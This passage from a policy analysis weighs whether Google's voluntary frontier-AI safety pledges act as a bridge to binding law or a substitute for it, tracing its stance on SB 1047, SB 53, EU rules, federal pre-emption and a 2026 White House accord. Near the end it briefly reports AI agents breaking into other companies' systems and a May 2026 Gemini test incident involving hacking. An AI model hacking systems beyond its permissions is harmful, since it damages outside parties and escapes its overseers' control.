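This suggests that laws and pledges can sensibly cover different things. Existing laws already cover many uses of AI. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans must still obey lending law. Pledges can cover how a developer tests a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Testing methods change quickly, and a company can revise a voluntary framework in months, while a detailed statute might require tests that researchers have already abandoned.

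Google also has a reasonable argument for national rules. It releases a model across the whole country at once, so it would have to satisfy every state's requirements. Preparing fifty versions of the same report would cost more than preparing one, and might not make anyone safer.

The duties at issue in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute are testing a frontier model, publishing the results and disclosing who outside the company took part. All three fall on the developer, and laws on the use of AI in banks or hospitals barely touch them. Google's pledges could therefore complement regulation of AI in general while taking the place of regulation of frontier models. Whether they do depends on how Google responded when lawmakers proposed making those duties binding.

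### Google's record on binding rules

#### California's SB 1047

Google openly opposed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill required measures before training and before deployment to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These requirements therefore partly overlapped with the testing Google had promised in Seoul in May 2024.

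In June 2024, weeks after the Seoul summit, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to California lawmakers and the governor's administration about a state AI bill. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, she argued that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation and do little about known risks. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a Google letter claiming that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI.

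This is the clearest case of Google opposing a law that partly overlapped with its pledges. An early version of the bill would have required a developer to make "a positive safety determination" before it began training a model. Google had promised in Seoul to assess risks and set its own thresholds, a much looser duty. A company could sincerely support its pledge and still think the bill went too far.

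Google also didn't mention the pledges in the quoted objections, where it argued that the bill was harmful and ineffective. The letters show that Google opposed one way of making safety duties binding, but not that it offered the pledges as an alternative.

Some trade associations came closer to that argument. In March 2024 a coalition led by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, wrote that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately. The federal effort then consisted largely of the White House commitments and President Biden's executive order. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) argued instead that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Google backs Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, but an association speaks for many companies, so its letter is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

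Pluribus News reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta criticized SB 1047 while saying they supported reasonable regulation. Anthropic had made much the same pledges as Google, but after Wiener amended the bill, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Google's pledges therefore didn't determine its position on the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

#### California's SB 53

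SB 53 is a better test of the bridge view than SB 1047, because it is much closer to what the companies had already promised. If Google had objected only to the stricter parts of SB 1047, it should have found SB 53 easier to accept.

Google's own position on SB 53 remains unconfirmed. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters, and Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. It lists three other business groups, including CalChamber, as opposed unless the legislature made further changes. The sponsors had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally.

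Anthropic, like Google, preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed SB 53 because AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". A company can therefore want a national law and still accept a state law until Congress passes one. OpenAI (2025) recommended in an August letter to Newsom that California align its rules with emerging global standards. The view that Google's pledges are a bridge to regulation would become much more plausible if Google took the same position as Anthropic, as would the view that they are a substitute for regulation if it privately lobbied against SB 53.

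#### New York and Illinois

It is also unconfirmed whether Google supported or opposed New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315. In March 2025 Google asked for federal pre-emption, which could have affected both, depending on how Congress wrote the law. Google therefore wanted federal policy to decide these questions, but we can't tell from the request whether it objected to New York's reporting duty or Illinois' annual audits.

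#### The European Union

In Europe, Google accepted binding duties that resemble its pledges. It signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, even though Meta, another large company, refused.

In announcing the decision, Google's Kent Walker wrote that the AI Act and the code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

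The signature is good evidence that Google can work under binding rules on testing and reporting, but weaker evidence that Google wanted them. The EU had already passed the Act, which would have applied to Google whether or not it signed, and the code offered a relatively predictable way to comply. Signing did not legally require Google to publish its results on release day.

#### Federal law

Google's clearest request, as reported by TechTarget, was for federal frameworks that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Google's pledges are about frontier AI development, so this request applies to them much more directly than the company's general remarks on AI applications do.

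Pre-emption could support either the bridge or the substitute view. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national duty to test models and publish the results, Google's pledges would become binding across the country. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with little, the pledges would again be the main source of those duties in the United States. Google's reference to "frameworks" implies some federal policy, but doesn't commit the company to supporting any particular duty.

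In the same filing, Google asked the government to limit mandatory disclosure. It objected to broad requirements like those under discussion in the EU, and to rules that would expose trade secrets or show people how to get around a model's safeguards. Commitment 6 and SB 53 make similar exceptions, so this does not mean Google opposed every safety report. But less than two weeks after the filing, it released its most capable model without one.

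#### The record by duty

In the table, a dash marks a position that remains unconfirmed, which is different from a refusal to take one.

| Measure | Google's own position | How it relates to Google's pledges |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Opposed | Safety measures before training and deployment, stricter than the pledges |
| California SB 53 | — | Public reports, including the role of outside testers |
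| New York RAISE Act | — | Public reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | Public reports and outside audits |
| EU code of practice | Signed, with reservations | Risk assessment, with reports to a regulator |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Supported | Could replace or remove the states' reporting duties |

Google's record on testing rules is mixed. It accepted binding rules in the EU once they were unavoidable, but opposed California's SB 1047 while it could still hope to stop the bill. The difference may reflect the content of the measures as well as politics, because SB 1047 regulated the decision to train a model more closely.

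Google is most clearly reluctant to accept binding rules on public reports. It asked the federal government to limit disclosure rules and to override state laws that might impose them, and the binding duty it did accept involves reports to a regulator. This fits the view that the pledges are a substitute for regulation better than the view that they are a bridge to it, though the case is weaker because Google's position on SB 53 is not known.

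Google has made no confirmed statement for or against a law that would require it to disclose its outside testers. SB 53 includes a weak version of this requirement, so Google's view of that bill is also relevant.

### Whether governments preferred pledges

A rival explanation is that governments chose voluntary pledges for their own reasons and Google accepted what they offered. A president can gather seven chief executives at the White House within months but needs Congress to create most new legal duties. Depp made this point in 2023, when the administration had produced mainly voluntary frameworks. Wang and colleagues also observe that much of global AI policy relies on companies voluntarily following government recommendations.

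British policy supports this explanation. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the vote, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, reports emerged in February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Ministers had a diplomatic reason to keep relying on pledges, regardless of what Google told them.

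American politicians were divided as well. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, then a Democratic member of Congress from San Francisco, and the city's mayor, London Breed, opposed SB 1047. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google Brain, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Company lobbying was one of several pressures on Newsom before he vetoed the bill.

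By 2026 the federal government was working closely with the companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House that August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. As the headline indicates, Washington kept the rulebook private, so outsiders would find it hard to tell who had asked for what.

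The White House and Seoul pledges probably took the form they did mainly because governments preferred it. That preference does not explain Google's conduct when lawmakers wanted more. Google asked California's legislature not to pass SB 1047, which it passed anyway. Google also asked the federal government to override the states before California, New York or Illinois had enacted the laws now in place.

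The two explanations are also connected, because what companies tell a government partly shapes its preferences, and Google has had many chances to argue its case. The Trump administration already favored light regulation before adopting it as policy, so Google's filing may have changed little. But Google used the filing to encourage that preference rather than reluctantly accept it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

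On 29 September 2026 Google made another voluntary commitment. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. The administration used "super intelligence" as its new official term for all artificial intelligence, not only systems far beyond human ability.

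The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that track what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

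The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems by accident. The Gemini test incident of May 2026 gave Google a reason to take this seriously.

The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny because the companies have committed to working with an external auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

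The accord adds little on public reporting. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires them to be published. Google could release another model without a safety report and still be following the accord. The Illinois law, by contrast, requires companies to publish some information about their audit results.

The accord is also less closely tied to future law than the 2023 commitments. The Biden White House wrote that new laws would be necessary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the 2026 text mentions only that its measures could become law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House presented it as a way to encourage more industry self-regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not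 sign, though both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

In the economists' model, companies promise more when the threat of regulation grows. The timing of the accord fits that model. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer, three states had passed laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. The companies then promised more on outside audits. But the same events would also lead a company that was sincerely worried about safety to promise more. The president wanted the accord too, and he opposed new restrictions, so it is very unlikely that he dropped a planned law because of it. If the accord does replace regulation, it will be because Congress or the states see less reason to act.

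Pichai described the accord as a platform for the industry to cooperate on safety standards. He emphasised testing models before they reach the market, which Google had promised twice before. In accounts of his statement, he did not ask Congress to make that promise binding. Google could do so in the next debate over pre-emption, since a federal law could include the audit that Pichai has just accepted. If Google instead cites the accord as a reason to override Illinois's audit requirement, it will be using a voluntary pledge in place of an existing law.
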